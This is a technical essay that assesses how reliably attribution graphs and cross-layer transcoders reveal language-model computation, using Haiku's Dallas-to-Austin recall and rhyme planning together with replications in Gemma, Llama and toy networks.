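In an invented graph, feature A drives B, B drives C, and C raises a word's score. A reads at layer 1, B at layer 3 and C at layer 6. A has activation 10 and its weight to B is 0.4, so it supplies 4 units of B's input. Other sources supply 2 more, and B's activation is 6. B supplies all 3 units of C's input, one through the MLP output of layer 3 and two through layers 4 and 5. C adds 6 to the word's score.

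A researcher now reverses A, setting it to −10, and patches layers 1 to 3. B's input becomes

$$6 + (-10 - 10) \times 0.4 = -2$$

B's input is now below its threshold, so its activation is zero. That input measures how well B's encoder vector lines up with the residual stream at layer 3. Nothing in the underlying model could have prevented the drop, because the researcher has fixed every MLP output that feeds into the stream by then, and the frozen attention patterns carry the change forward exactly as they do in the graph. The experiment therefore repeats the calculation that produced the edge from A to B. It would give the same result even if B were an artifact of the transcoder that played no role in the model's computation.

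C is different because the model's own MLPs at layers 4 and 5 run between the patch and C. The table compares a model that computes C from B with one that doesn't.

| | Ordinary run | A reversed, model uses B | A reversed, model bypasses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation of C | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C's contribution to the word's score | 6 | 2 | 6 |

In the model that bypasses B, layers 4 and 5 produce the signal for C from something else in the residual stream. The transcoder wrongly attributes that signal to B, perhaps because B and the actual source nearly always occur together. The mistake shows only in C and the word. Ameisen and colleagues say of a similar chain that the effect on B comes "for free" and that the real test is what happens after B.

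Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways effects after the patched range can differ from the graph. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or an indirect effect in the graph may not exist in the underlying model. The second is a failure of mechanistic faithfulness.

Even in the model that uses B, C falls only to 1, because B's contribution through layer 3 lies inside the patched range and the patch holds it at its old value. If the range ran to layer 5, C wouldn't fall at all, and a correct graph would seem wrong. Ameisen and colleagues used this reasoning on an acronym prompt to predict that the effect of some features would level off for ranges that ended before layer 13, where the next groups in the chain begin, and shrink for longer ones.

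Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which recomputes the features inside the range as it goes. B's contribution at layer 3 would then vanish too, and C would fall to zero. This captures more of A's effect, but it relies on the replacement model to compute what happens inside the range, which is what the test is supposed to check. It also has to translate repeatedly between the model's activity and the transcoder's features, so errors can accumulate. They preferred constrained patching for testing graphs because it is simpler and more precise.

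### Which results tested the Texas step and the planned rhyme

In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" corresponds to A, "Texas" to B and "say Austin" to C. When the researchers inhibited "Dallas", the drop in the Texas features was almost automatic. The drop in "say Austin" is a better test, but the graph also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so inhibiting "Dallas" lowers "say Austin" even if the Texas features contribute nothing.

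Inhibiting the Texas features directly avoids the shortcut. But "say Austin" is now the next feature in the chain, so its drop is also nearly automatic, and only Haiku's answer remains as a test. The drop in "say a capital" after the researchers inhibited "capital" is nearly automatic for the same reason.

The results in which a group hardly changed are a little more informative. The graph had no important edge from "Dallas" to "say a capital", so the patch itself should not change "say a capital". Haiku's later layers could still have weakened "say a capital" in response to the loss of "Dallas", but they mostly didn't.

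When the researchers suppressed the "it" rhyme at the line break of the carrot couplet, the drop in "rabbit" and "habit" was again a direct effect. Any drop in the comparison features after they suppressed "rabbit" is also a direct effect, because the graph has an edge between "rabbit" and those features. The patch could not have produced the new wording, "a powerful habit", by itself. A different continuation at that point means Haiku's own later layers responded to the change.

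This is why Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to effects on the output, which are also simple to interpret. That seems right, and it leaves considerably less relevant evidence. Support for the two claims here comes mostly from the words Haiku produced, although their diagrams also show many groups falling to some percentage of their original activity, which look like separate confirmations.

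### Other choices that favoured a positive result

The output tests have their own weaknesses. The researchers made several choices that raised the chance of seeing the expected effect, though they had a reason for each.

#### Frozen attention

The edges in a graph are valid only for the attention patterns of one run, so the researchers held those patterns fixed in their experiments. But this also stops the model from compensating by shifting its attention. If Haiku lost its Texas signal in normal operation, the final token might attend more strongly to "Dallas" and recover the answer that way, which it can't do with attention frozen. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave out any effect an intervention would have had on attention.

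Freezing attention can also hide a real mechanism. In the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, *Circuit Tracing* reports that freezing attention keeps the answer from changing, so the choice of "B" must depend on where the model attends. When Haiku gives the opposite of "petit" in French, the antonym features seem to influence the "large" features mainly by changing where the model attends. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of counterexample to their method, because the graph can't show the interaction.

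Reusing recorded attention patterns matters more for the rhyme than for Texas, because a plan at the line break can reach the end of the line, several tokens later, only through attention. When the researchers kept the line as far as "starving", they could reuse the recorded patterns, which in effect directed Haiku's attention back to the line break. When Haiku rewrote the whole line, the new tokens had no recorded patterns, so it presumably computed its own attention. The rewritten lines are therefore a less constrained test, and many of them still led up to "green".

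#### Strong steering

Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of steering strength as somewhat ad hoc. Switching features off often wasn't enough to change the output, so they used negative multiples of the features' activations. When they inserted a feature, they often made it much more active than it usually is. They suspect they needed such strong interventions because their experiments capture only part of a mechanism, even when the graph describes it correctly.

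In the invented example, switching A off removes 4 of B's 6 units of input and leaves B active at 2, because the other sources are untouched. Some of those sources might be error nodes, which the researcher can't interpret. Reversing A removes 8 units and silences B. This makes up for the untouched sources, but it also puts the model in a state it would rarely or never reach on its own.

Some interventions changed Haiku's answer only when features were set far above their normal activation. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the features for antonyms with features for synonyms, so that the model would give a word similar to "small" instead of its opposite. They inserted the synonym features at six times their activation on an ordinary synonym prompt, and the synonym became more likely than the antonym at about four times. Lindsey and colleagues call this strength unnatural, but they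 found it encouraging that the switch happened at a similar strength in English, French and Chinese.

#### Groups of features

The researchers usually changed a whole supernode at once because a single feature often covers only part of a concept. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a true "say during" feature, one that was active on all of them, but found none. On the acronym prompt, one supernode contained a single feature, and reversing it had only a minor effect on the output. The researchers had to steer it to −5 times its original activation to see a clear effect.

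Intervening on a group of features is more likely to affect the whole concept than intervening on one, but it gives less information about each feature. If intervening on a group of six changes the answer, one feature might be causing nearly all of the change, and the labels on the other five could be wrong.

#### The most effective range of layers

No single patching range suits every group of features, because a patch that is too long blocks the later steps and one that is too short misses part of a feature's contribution. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect. On the acronym prompt, that was the range that most reduced the expected answer's score.

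Taking the largest of several results exaggerates the typical effect. This can't easily explain a specific new answer such as "Sacramento", but it makes the sizes of the reported drops hard to interpret. A fairer comparison would apply the same search over ranges to some groups that are irrelevant according to the graph, and measure their largest effects.

### Checks across many features

Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests that didn't depend on a few chosen stories. For one of them, they switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed. They compared these changes with a score for how strongly each feature influences another through all the paths between them. If $M$ holds the graph's edges with their signs removed, scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1, the influence scores are

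$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots$$

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers two-step paths, and so on. In the invented example, A supplies two thirds of B's input and B supplies all of C's input, so A's influence on C is two thirds.

The rank correlation between influence scores and measured effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs of features in the same order. Few pairs had a high influence score and no measured effect, or the reverse. Ameisen and colleagues seem to have run this test on the 18-layer research model they used for their other graph evaluations, not on Haiku.

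A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs usually identify which features influence which others. But it doesn't test whether a feature excites or inhibits another, because the researchers removed the signs. It also includes some automatic effects. Each patch covered the layer where the feature reads and the next two, so direct effects on features within those layers were guaranteed. A separate correlation for pairs further apart would be more useful for judging a chain like the one from Dallas to Austin, but the paper doesn't give one.

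In a related test, also on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues measured how much switching off each feature changed the model's output probabilities. The influence score predicted this change better than the feature's direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation alone. This supports tracing paths of several steps rather than looking only at direct edges.

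Others have since used this kind of test on attribution graphs for the image generator FLUX.1 (*DifFRACT*, 2026). *DifFRACT* explains that the ablations have to take place in the original model because the same ablation in the local replacement model would agree with the graph by definition. It reports agreement comparable to that for language models, although the two tests are not identical.

In their most demanding check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes at one token in the local replacement model and the 18-layer model, with attention frozen in both. Some changes followed the features' vectors and others pointed in random directions. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

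These two numbers fit together. If two changes have the same size and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared difference between them, divided by the squared size of either, is

$$2 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.4$$

So after one layer, the error is about what we would expect if the replacement model got the size of the change roughly right and its direction somewhat wrong. (Both figures are averages, so this is only approximate.)

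Over more layers, the predicted direction gradually became less accurate, and the predicted size could be wildly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen rescaling factors cause this. In the underlying model, these factors adjust when the residual stream grows, which limits how far a disturbance can spread. They stay fixed in the local replacement model, so a disturbance can keep growing.

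It is unclear how well these figures apply to Haiku. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, roughly half of Haiku's, which suggests that Haiku's replacement model might be less faithful. But as Ameisen and colleagues made their transcoders larger, faithfulness got slightly worse even though reconstruction improved.

### Why coarse tests can succeed when detailed predictions fail

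Ameisen and colleagues point out that the growing errors seem at odds with how often their interventions worked. The interventions succeeded partly because they tested much less than the graph implies. In principle, a researcher should be able to use the graph to predict how changing any feature at any layer will affect any other feature. Ameisen and colleagues changed groups of features over the most effective range of layers, then checked whether other groups and the output moved in the expected direction. They describe this validation as "very coarse".

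Suppose the graph implies that reversing one group of features should reduce another group's activation by 80%, but the actual reduction is 20%. A test that checks only the direction of the effect would count this as a success. If the researcher then steers harder, the reduction may reach 80%, which would hide the graph's error. Over several layers, the replacement model predicts the size of an effect least accurately, and researchers change that size when they choose the steering strength.

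An experiment on addition shows the difference between the two standards. Haiku works out 36 + 59 partly through features for the last digits, and the graph has a separate path for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, which supports the idea of separate paths. The last digit is harder to interpret. Haiku would get an 8 by adding 9 and 9, as if a 9 had replaced the 6. By the same logic, reversing the features for 9 should make Haiku add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers.

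Detailed predictions sometimes succeed. Haiku used the same addition features to complete the year in a journal citation, where the volume number ended in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ended in 9. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 + 9" with features for "9 + 9", Haiku's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

A coarse test might miss that a feature doesn't do what it appears to do, as a replication on a better understood mechanism shows. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT for GPT-2 Small and gave the model the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons that promote end years later than the start year and suppress earlier ones. The CLT's features looked right at first, because they were most active just before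 large numbers in ordinary text. But one of the most influential features favoured end years above about 60 with no clear dependence on the start year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790.

If a researcher inhibited this feature on the original prompt and late years became less likely, the result would seem to confirm that it is a "greater than" feature, even though it makes no comparison. Testing many start years revealed this problem, which a single prompt would not have revealed. Goodfire examined each feature's contribution in isolation, so several features together might still make the comparison.

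### What the March 2025 evidence established

For the Dallas question, the swaps are good evidence for the second hop, from a state to its capital. The first hop, from Dallas to Texas, had almost no independent test, because the drop in Texas was nearly automatic. This gap is small, since the Texas features were active in an ordinary run and "Dallas" is the only word in the prompt that points to Texas. The larger gap is that strong steering with frozen attention can't show how much Haiku normally depends on Texas. Haiku probably uses the Texas step on this prompt, but the experiments didn't establish that the step is necessary.

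The evidence for the planned rhyme was somewhat firmer, because the wording changed well before the rhyme and the rewritten lines probably didn't depend on frozen attention. It shows that Haiku's state at the line break can determine both the ending and the words leading up to it. The evidence that Haiku uses plans of its own was weaker, because it came from very strong suppression in a single couplet.

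## Evidence from August 2025 to October 2026 that transcoders can hide or add reasoning steps

In Haiku's attribution graph, Dallas leads to Austin both through Texas and directly. The strong interventions on Haiku couldn't show how much each route normally contributes, and the edge strengths in the graph are only as reliable as the transcoder that produced them. Researchers have since trained transcoders on small networks whose steps they know exactly, to see how a transcoder can go wrong. A few gave the right outputs through steps that differed from the network's.

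### Shorter paths in cross-layer graphs

An earlier warning sign came from *Circuit Tracing*, in which Ameisen and colleagues measured the average number of edges between the prompt and the output, weighting paths by their influence. In graphs for their 18-layer research model, the average was 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders that had the same total number of features.

On the prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, the CLT graph merges the seven Copenhagen features, which loses little because they all represent the same thing. But it also omits the interaction between Copenhagen and Denmark features. Going from Copenhagen to Denmark is a step between concepts, like going from Dallas to Texas, so the omission matters if the underlying model also performs that step.

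CLTs do better on a common quality measure, the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt through features alone and not from error nodes. The CLT scored 0.61 and the per-layer transcoders 0.37. However, short paths raise this score automatically, because each extra step is another chance for an error node to contribute. At a typical node, features and tokens supplied 80% of the input in the CLT graphs and 78% in the per-layer ones. If every step kept that share, the average path would keep

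$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

These are close to the actual scores. This rough calculation suggests that most of the CLT's advantage comes from having fewer steps, which is good only if the model doesn't actually perform the missing steps.

### A transcoder that memorises what the network computes

A transcoder can also add something. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example. Olah, who also worked on *Circuit Tracing*, used a network that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It needs two neurons for each number:

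$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly the network's ReLU neurons, which set negative values to zero and leave the others unchanged. Olah then made one list, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that responded to this list and produced the whole answer for it at once. The network has no such unit and processes this list like any other.

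Memorising the list lets the transcoder activate one feature instead of three, which lowers its penalty for feature activity. The effect therefore needs both a repeated example and this penalty. Olah removed the feature by also training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian, a table of how much a slight change in each input would change each output. The note describes these results as preliminary and deserving low confidence.

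### A CLT that turns two steps into one

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, give an example closer to the Dallas question, because their network needs an intermediate result. They set its weights by hand to compute

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

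$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, $e$ is 1. If it is the other way round, $f$ is 1. If $a$ and $b$ are the same, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

When both XORs are true, the four neurons add up to 2 and $i$ is 1. Otherwise they add up to 1 or 0, and $i$ is 0. The second layer computes the answer from the first layer's results, so the network really does take two steps.

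Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. In the second layer, the per-layer transcoder read from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the network does. With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT never activated a second-layer feature and used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of these features each activated on just one of the four inputs whose answer is true, and wrote the correct outputs for both layers.

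A single step is enough for this. For example, $a-b+c-d$ equals 4 when $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, and is at most 2 for every other input. A feature with a threshold of 3 can therefore recognise that case directly from the inputs, without using either XOR. An attribution graph based on this CLT would connect the inputs straight to the answer, but cutting the connection between the network's two layers destroys the answer.

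### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used charges each active feature

$$\tanh\left(k\, s\, \lVert W \rVert\right)$$

times a constant. Here $s$ is the feature's activation, $k$ is another constant, and $\lVert W \rVert$ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. Suppose that $k s = 1$ and the feature writes a vector of length 1 to one layer. The charge is $\tanh(1)$, or 0.76. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to a second layer, the joined length rises to $\sqrt{2}$ and the charge to 0.89. Activating a separate feature to do the second job would cost another 0.76, about six times as much as the extra 0.13.

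The rest of the training objective rewards accurate outputs regardless of which features produce them. Training therefore favours a single early feature when it can replace two successive ones.

Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately. Someone who tried a version of this on Qwen 3, a family of open models from Alibaba, informally reported little change in how active features were spread across the layers. The penalty's tanh function may be why, since it flattens out at high values. If two vectors of length 1 were penalized on their combined length of 2, the penalty would be 0.96, and the second vector would still add only 0.20 of that.

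The network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table needs only 16 entries. Language has vastly more possible inputs, and a CLT can't have a feature for every combination of a city and a question. The CLT seems more likely to skip steps for common combinations than for rare ones.

### Evidence from real language models

Nobody knows the true steps in a real language model, so Lange and colleagues looked for indirect signs. They trained both cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. Since both kinds were trained in much the same way, the difference probably comes from the cross-layer design.

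In Gemma-2-2B, features in the first two layers made nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's (CLT's) contribution to the most likely output. With the per-layer transcoders, all layers contributed about equally. This comparison is weaker because the two kinds of transcoder came from different projects. Also, a cross-layer feature's contribution is counted at the layer it reads from, even if it writes mostly to much later layers, so harmlessly merging seven Copenhagen features would have the same effect on this measure as skipping a real step.

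Not all CLTs favour the earliest layers so strongly. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base and let it distribute 360 active features per token across the layers. It used the most in layer 16, about 14, and fewer than one in the last layer. A CLT with JumpReLU, the function Anthropic used, also peaked in layer 16. Layer 3 still had nearly 14 active features despite being easy to reconstruct, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to the ease of writing to later layers. The incentive to favour early layers therefore seems real, but its effect varies with the model and the training.

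#### The software licence

The most direct comparison between graphs uses the MIT licence, a standard software licence that language models have often memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, this prediction comes from two groups of late features combined. One group promotes all forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling", while the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another such verb. The graph suggests that Gemma uses general knowledge of grammar even when reciting memorised text.

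Lange and colleagues found no counterpart in the CLT graph to the verb-list features. That graph's "sell" feature was connected mainly to features in the first two layers that identify particular words or are always active. Someone reading only this graph would conclude that Gemma had simply looked up the next word.

They then tested the verb-list features, which responded as expected to 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and to none of 20 control prompts. Setting the features to −0.7 times their normal activation made Gemma write "selling" instead of "sell". The same change had a similar effect on a made-up licence, which Gemma can't have memorised. The features therefore correspond to something that can affect Gemma's grammar, although reversing them doesn't show how much Gemma relies on that in the original licence.

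One objection is that this CLT may just lack one feature. Every transcoder misses some, so a single omission doesn't show that CLTs systematically skip steps. Lange and colleagues respond that the penalty makes such omissions more likely, but they acknowledge that they need more cases. They also concede that the CLT might represent the licence correctly and that the per-layer transcoder might have added intermediate structure that isn't in the model.

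There is some reason to take this last possibility seriously. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the Jacobians of per-layer transcoders with those of the MLPs they replace in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match, and about 0.05 for features that didn't correspond to a single neuron. Olah expects even a good transcoder to match the Jacobian imperfectly, because neurons that serve several concepts add irrelevant detail to it. The low figures make it hard to assume that a per-layer graph is correct, though they don't prove that the features are artifacts of the transcoder.

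Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked at two open CLTs and found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They call this result preliminary.

### Transcoders that compensate for each other's errors

When transcoders replace several layers at once, later transcoders can learn to correct mistakes made by earlier ones. The original network makes no such corrections, so this is another way transcoders can produce the right output through steps the network doesn't take.

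*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tests for this by comparing clean and error-carrying inputs in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The table shows how much the model's prediction loss rises from its original 2.71 when per-layer transcoders replace all four MLPs.

| | Tested on clean inputs | Tested on error-carrying inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
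| Trained on error-carrying inputs | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

When the loss rises by 3, the model typically gives the correct next token about a twentieth of its previous probability. Transcoders that seemed accurate under one condition therefore failed badly under the other, as did CLTs. The paper's own method, which splits up the model's weights instead of training substitutes for its MLPs, raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under both conditions.

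Transcoders trained one layer at a time were less fragile. Inserting a single one raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, and inserting all four together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99.

These numbers don't carry over directly to Haiku. The transcoders in this comparison learned to match the model's final predictions, which leaves them free to divide the computation in unusual ways. Anthropic trained its CLT to match the output of every MLP, which allows less compensation. The error nodes in a local replacement model also restore clean inputs at every layer until someone intervenes on the model. The problem could return when a researcher uses the graph to predict an intervention's effect, and Anthropic's own perturbation measurements became less accurate over several layers.

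### What collapse could do to the Texas step

None of these experiments used Haiku, so applying their results to the two findings requires inference. A CLT that merges two steps into one would tend to remove the Texas features from the graph or make them look less important, so this fault can't explain why Anthropic's researchers found them. If anything, finding Texas with a CLT is slightly stronger evidence than finding it with per-layer transcoders, because training gives a CLT more of a push to leave it out.

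The direct path from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful. Suppose the "say Austin" features should receive 3 units of input through Texas and 1 directly from Dallas. In a CLT, the Dallas features could write 2 of those 3 units directly. The graph would then show 1 unit through Texas and 3 directly from Dallas, with the same total and the same answer. The CLT would still need Texas features for other prompts, but the penalty applies whenever a feature is active, so relying on them less here would reduce the penalty slightly.

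Olah's example suggests the same thing. If sentences linking Dallas, capitals and Austin were common in the transcoder's training data, the transcoder might have memorised the connection even if Haiku reaches Austin through Texas. The swaps with California and Georgia support the Texas step independently of the graph, but the shortcut that Lindsey and colleagues describe has no comparable support, so its apparent strength could be partly or even mostly an artefact.

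Researchers could check this by removing only the normal amount of Texas signal from Haiku. In the example, the graph implies that Austin would lose a quarter of its support. If Austin lost three quarters, the graph would have exaggerated the direct path. Researchers should find the Texas signal without the CLT, perhaps by comparing Haiku's internal states on prompts about cities in Texas and in other states. Otherwise they might remove only the part of the signal that the CLT assigned to Texas.

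### What collapse could do to the timing of a rhyme plan

In the rhyme example, collapse could make Haiku seem to compute "rabbit" in an earlier layer than it does, because collapse moves computation to an earlier layer at the same token. It can't have moved the "rabbit" features from the end of the line back to the line break, because a CLT feature can write to later layers but not to another token's MLPs.

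Collapse could also hide a later choice between rhyme words. Haiku might only represent "rabbit" and "habit" as candidates at the line break, then select one at "starving", after attention has brought both forward. If the CLT missed that selection, the graph would lead from "rabbit" at the line break almost straight to the output, making it look as if Haiku had selected the word several tokens earlier than it did.

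In later replications on small models, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that models predicting a rhyme for "bent" seemed to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with features for the rhyme itself. They couldn't tell whether the models really combine these rough clues or the transcoder had split one rhyme feature into several. This uncertainty affects how a model gets from a sound to candidate words more than when it does so.

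In Anthropic's test, steering had an effect only at the line break. That is evidence against Haiku choosing its rhyme word late in the line, but it doesn't rule it out, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features that the researchers suppressed are active only at the line break. If Haiku represents its choice in some other form at "starving", suppressing those features there wouldn't affect that choice.

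Activation patching could test this without a transcoder. Researchers would take two couplets whose second lines are identical through "starving" but which lead Haiku to different rhymes. They would copy Haiku's whole internal state from one run to the other, one token and one layer at a time. If Haiku chooses the word at the line break, copying the state there should be enough to change the rhyme. They could then copy only the state at "starving", using the middle layers because copying the last layers would change the word in any case, as Haiku is about to produce it. If the rhyme changed, the state at "starving" would already contain the choice or a copy of it. To distinguish between these, they could copy the line-break state again while keeping the original states at "starving". If Haiku kept its original rhyme, the line-break state would no longer determine the word by that point.

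## Two-hop recall retested in open models, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025 several groups have tested models with public weights on the Dallas question, mostly Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Some trained transcoders and followed Anthropic's method closely. Others traced the models' own neurons, which avoids the faults of transcoders but has other problems.

### The Dallas graph in Gemma

Circuit-tracer is a free library for drawing attribution graphs. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) use the Dallas question as a worked example. They trained a CLT with 2.5 million features for Gemma-2-2B, drew the graph and labelled its features by hand. The graph had Texas features between Dallas and Austin, and a second graph, for Oakland, had California features. In their multi-lab report on Neuronpedia, Lindsey and colleagues add that Gemma, like Haiku, has "shortcut"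 paths from Dallas straight to Austin. Those paths are as hard to interpret in Gemma as in Haiku because a transcoder can exaggerate them.

Hanna and colleagues then repeated the swap. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original activation. Austin's probability fell from 44% to 9%, and Sacramento became the likeliest answer at 30%. The next likeliest was "San", at 11%, perhaps the start of "San Francisco", so the California features may have promoted Californian cities in general as well as the capital. (The paper's text and its chart word the prompt slightly differently.)

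This reproduces the result on Haiku and its main weakness, which is that the swap can succeed even when little of Austin's support comes through Texas. In the simplified calculation used for Haiku, multipliers of −4 and 10 make the swap succeed when $14t > d$, where $t$ is the normal support for Austin through Texas and $d$ is the support that bypasses Texas. Sacramento would therefore win even if Texas normally supplied only slightly more than one-fifteenth of Austin's support.

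The experiment also used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21, a range late enough for every edited feature to have an effect. As a result, only the MLPs in the last four of Gemma's 26 layers could change in response to the edits.

### Swapping every state for every other

One swap might succeed only because of the states chosen. Birardi and Paulo ran swaps between all 50 US states in Gemma-2-2B for *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (2026; first version posted November 2025).

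Each state needed its own graph, and there were far too many to label by hand. For each graph, a language model wrote four or five short probe prompts about the concepts involved. Fixed rules then grouped the graph's features by the words they responded to across those prompts. On the Dallas graph, the rules sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, including "Texas", "Austin" and "Say (Austin)".

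To swap one state for another, Birardi and Paulo suppressed groups from the first state's graph and amplified the matching groups from the second state's. They counted a swap as successful if Gemma's continuation contained the first token of the new capital. As controls, they used random features from the same layers, and the features with the most influence in the graph regardless of label.

| Features used in the swap | Other states swapped for Texas | All 2,450 ordered pairs of states |
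|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 72.8% |
| Human-labelled Texas groups | 38 of 49 | not available |
| Most influential features | 6 of 49 | 4.2% |
| Random features | 0 of 49 | 0.7% |

Only the Dallas graph had human labels, so the comparison with those labels always swaps in Texas. A result of 40 to 38 is effectively a tie.

The gap between the labelled groups and the controls is very large. It is also better evidence than the original swaps in one respect, because Birardi and Paulo let attention change. Gemma could have recovered the first state's capital through attention but mostly did not.

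The random control also confirms that losing the right answer is weak evidence about what the labelled features do. In three of the four kinds of question tested, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, without steering Gemma towards any particular new one.

For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the pair if any attempt succeeded. The 72.8% therefore overstates the chance that a given swap will work. The controls had a strength search too, so the comparison with them is reasonably fair.

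Some of the successful combinations also included capital features. Amplifying "Say (Austin)" can make Gemma output "Austin" without any step from Texas to its capital, so only swaps that changed just the state features test that step. The overall rate includes both kinds of swap.

The amplification strengths are more encouraging. Successful swaps amplified the new features by factors clustered around 2.4 and 6.9, below the default of 20. A swap that works at 2.4 is much closer to what Gemma does on an ordinary prompt than one that needs 20.

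Success also depended on the kind of question. Swaps worked for 78% of pairs when the prompt asked who wrote the book a character appears in, 42% when it asked who founded the company behind a product, and 19% when it asked for the first name of a painting's artist. Birardi and Paulo can't tell whether the failures come from their grouping, the graphs or the transcoder. Gemma may also answer some of those questions without taking two steps.

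### Tracing a model's own neurons

All of these swaps use transcoder features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead traced circuits through the model's MLP neurons.

Researchers had mostly avoided building circuits from neurons because so many neurons have mixed meanings. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons wrongly used the MLP's outputs instead of the neurons inside it. On a test of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. About 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form. They checked this in Llama itself by setting all the remaining neurons to their average activations and testing whether the preference remained.

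To find the important neurons, they give each one a score:

$$\text{score} = a \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ is the quantity to explain, which in the capitals study is the sum of the five highest logits. The derivative is the rate at which $m$ would change with $a$. The calculation treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value on that prompt. It also holds the attention patterns fixed. Where the model multiplies two quantities, the calculation halves the credit each receives. Otherwise, in $3 \times 4$, both numbers would get credit for the full 12.

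This removes one important source of artefacts. The circuit is made of Llama's own neurons, so it can't contain units that exist only in a transcoder, and no training penalty favours merging two steps into one. There are also no error nodes at which tracing has to stop.

The scores can still be wrong, because the method treats values as constant that actually change with the input. Llama's neurons use a function called SiLU, which multiplies its input $x$ by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $x$. When $x$ is 2, that number is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. If $x$ drops to 1, the frozen multiplier gives a predicted output of 0.88, but the true output is 0.73. If $x$ changes to −2, the prediction is −1.76 and the true output is −0.24. The method is therefore least reliable for the large changes that steering experiments often make. It also freezes attention, so, like Anthropic's graphs,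 it doesn't show what determines which tokens the model attends to.

The labels can be wrong as well. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups as in Haiku's graph. They call the match striking, but it is less so because they knew which groups to look for and had 257 neurons to choose from. The "Dallas" and "Texas" groups have just two neurons each. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so both could reasonably have gone in the "Texas" group.

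### Steering neurons in Llama

Researchers can test how these neurons affect Llama's answers regardless of how the neurons are labeled. Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. This changed the most likely answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the two Texas neurons, Llama named the capitals of other states instead. The same thing happened in Haiku. The Llama experiment did not use a transcoder, but it has the same ambiguity about negative multiples.

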